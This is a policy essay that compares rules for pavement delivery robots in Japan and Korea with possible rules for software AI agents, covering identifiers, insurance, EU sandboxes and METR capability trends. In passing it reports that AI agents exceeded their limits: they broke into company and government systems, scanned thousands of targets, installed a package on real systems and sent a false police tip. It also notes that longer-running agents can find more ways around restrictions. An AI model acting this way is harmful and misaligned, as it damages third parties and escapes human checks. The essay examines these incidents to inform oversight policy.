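Stopping an agent can cause harm. If it halts after cancelling an old insurance policy but before buying the new one, the customer is uninsured. Designers of lifting robots had to solve a similar problem, because a robot might stop while holding a resident. An agent likewise needs a safe state to stop in.

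### A number plate for agents

Under Japan's notification rule, the police have the name of someone to contact and the robot must display a number. The Philadelphia form had neither a contact name nor a number, so nobody reading it could have traced it to Anthropic.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes similar measures for software agents, including identifiers that tie an agent's actions to the person or organisation behind it, and ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Part of this already exists in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that sites can recognise them and decide whether to let the agent in.

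A signature shows which company's agent has arrived but not necessarily which customer sent it. An identifier also works only for operators willing to use one. An unsigned agent can look like a person using a browser, so it is harder to spot than an unnumbered robot on a pavement. Sites that refused all unsigned visitors would turn away most humans.

A register of individual agents would be less practical than Japan's robot notifications, since a firm may start thousands of agents and end them within hours. Registering operators makes more sense. The EU's AI Act takes a related approach with its database of high-risk systems, which lists products and their providers instead of each running copy, but many agents will not count as high-risk.

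### Insurance for the operator

Korea requires operators of pavement robots to insure them, but no country seems to require insurance for software agents. A voluntary market has begun. The American start-up AIUC has offered cover for AI agents since 2025, combined with audits against its own standard.

Insurers will probably find it harder to price cover for agents than for robots. One delivery robot that fails to detect a kerb causes a small, local loss, but a flaw in a new model may lead every customer's agent to make the same mistake in the same week, and the insurer then has to pay all the claims together.

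Insurance also depends on the victim knowing about the loss. The parents of the child burned by soup from a serving robot could claim, but a company may never find out that an agent has copied its passwords.

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires each EU member state to set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority and develops or tests its system under supervision. It then receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority does not fine it for breaches of the Act, but the company remains liable for damage to others.

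These sandboxes are closer to Japan's than to Korea's because they mainly help firms comply with the rules rather than waive them. That may make them less attractive to agent developers, who usually do not need an exemption to operate.

The Act also sets conditions for testing certain high-risk systems in the real world, inside or outside a sandbox. A test can normally last up to six months and be extended once by the same length. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A recruitment tool could meet these conditions, but an agent that browses random pages could not ask every site owner for consent beforehand, and no one could reverse its disclosure of a password. If lawmakers extended the conditions to agents, much live testing would have to move to sites whose owners had volunteered. Testing would be slower,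 but the volunteers could report problems to the developer.

### Harm without weight or speed

Regulators in both countries could keep checks on pavement robots fairly light because a small, slow machine can do only limited damage. Software agents have no such physical limit. A company can usefully cap an agent's spending, its number of requests or how many copies run at once, but these caps don't track harm the way weight and speed do in a collision, since the false tip took only one request.

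Without limits, software agents reach many targets. According to Fortune (2026), one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. At Panasonic's estimate of 11 parcels a day, one pavement robot would need more than two years to visit that many doors. In another incident, a software package from a Claude test was live for about an hour, during which 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner.

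Distance makes enforcement harder too. A police officer can press the stop button on a delivery robot, and the robot's operator has notified the authorities in that prefecture. A software agent's operator may be in a different country from the victim. Bot Mutiny mentions that OpenAI agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government, which can't simply send an officer to the operator's premises.

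The victims may also be unaware of the harm. Fortune reports that none of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had detected the intrusions before the company told them. Anthropic did not discover a fourth case, from January, until August. An accident count based on complaints would have included none of the four, making the agents' safety record look better than that of many careful robot trials.

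Software agents are in one respect easier to study than robots, because their operators can keep a complete record of every step, whereas Tsukuba's organisers mostly counted kilometres and accidents. If a regulator could require companies to keep these records and search them for near misses, it would have far better evidence than Japan or Korea gathered from robots on pavements. The records contain customers' private business, so companies would have to be careful about who reads them.

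Copying can also help with repairs, because a company that hosts its own model can correct or withdraw it everywhere at once. But the company can't recall copies of an open-weight model from other people's computers.

### Four years and 3.6 months

Korea took about 47 months to get from its first delivery-robot exemption to a general law. The robots improved in that time, but they still carried parcels along pavements at about walking pace, so lawmakers could use what they had learned from the first trials.

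The evaluation organisation METR tracks how quickly agents change by estimating a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. The table applies that rate to three periods from the robot cases. The last column uses the slower doubling time of about seven months that METR estimated in 2025.

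| Period | Months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese police permit for a pavement trial | 6 | 3 times | 2 times |
| Korean exemption before extension | 24 | 100 times | 11 times |
| Korea's first exemption to its law | 47 | 8,500 times | 105 times |

The factor of 8,500 should not be taken literally, because Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for current public models, and multiplying 27 hours by 8,500 gives a task that would take one person more than a century. But even at the slower rate, by the end of a two-year exemption agents would be attempting much longer jobs than those in the original application.

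*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time matters more to a lawmaker, because at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months.

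*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Naam (2026) raises the broadest objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal figures grew at METR's pace, they would trail the extrapolations by about a year and a half. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that, so the real delay could be longer.

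These figures don't measure danger. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sent the false tip by filling in a short form. Longer horizons still matter because an agent that works for days takes more steps between human checks and can find more ways around a restriction.

Guidance can keep up with changes in software agents better than legislation can. Singapore updated its framework on 20 May 2026, four months after its launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A legislature could combine binding rules with quick updates by writing the duties to report, keep records and pay compensation into law and leaving the technical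 limits to guidance.

### Are robots the right model?

The case for learning from robots is that the same measures recur. MDDI doesn't mention robots in its announcement, but a limited area, a human with the power to refuse and tests before use would be familiar to the police in Tsukuba. The conflicts of interest are also similar. Anthropic ran the tests, found the incidents, judged their severity and published the account, much as Tsukuba organised the Segway trials and reported on their safety. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the company's openness but said the disclosure showed the need for credible third-party verification.

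The argument against applying robot rules to software agents is that these rules depend on things agents lack, such as a location, a top speed and witnesses. Automated share trading is arguably a closer precedent. It also involves fast programs that act at a distance, and EU rules already require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Lawmakers who started from pavement robots might spend years defining zones and certificates for systems that will have changed before any are certified.

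The objection is a strong reason not to copy the physical limits and the timetable, but a much weaker reason not to borrow the rules on who checks and who reports. Japan's delivery robot association, for instance, plans to make firms report accidents within 24 hours. Under a similar deadline, counted from discovery, the Philadelphia police would have been warned on 29 September instead of 7 or 8 October. The deadline would not have shortened the 72 days before that, when the only records of the mistake were in Anthropic's logs and a police spam folder.
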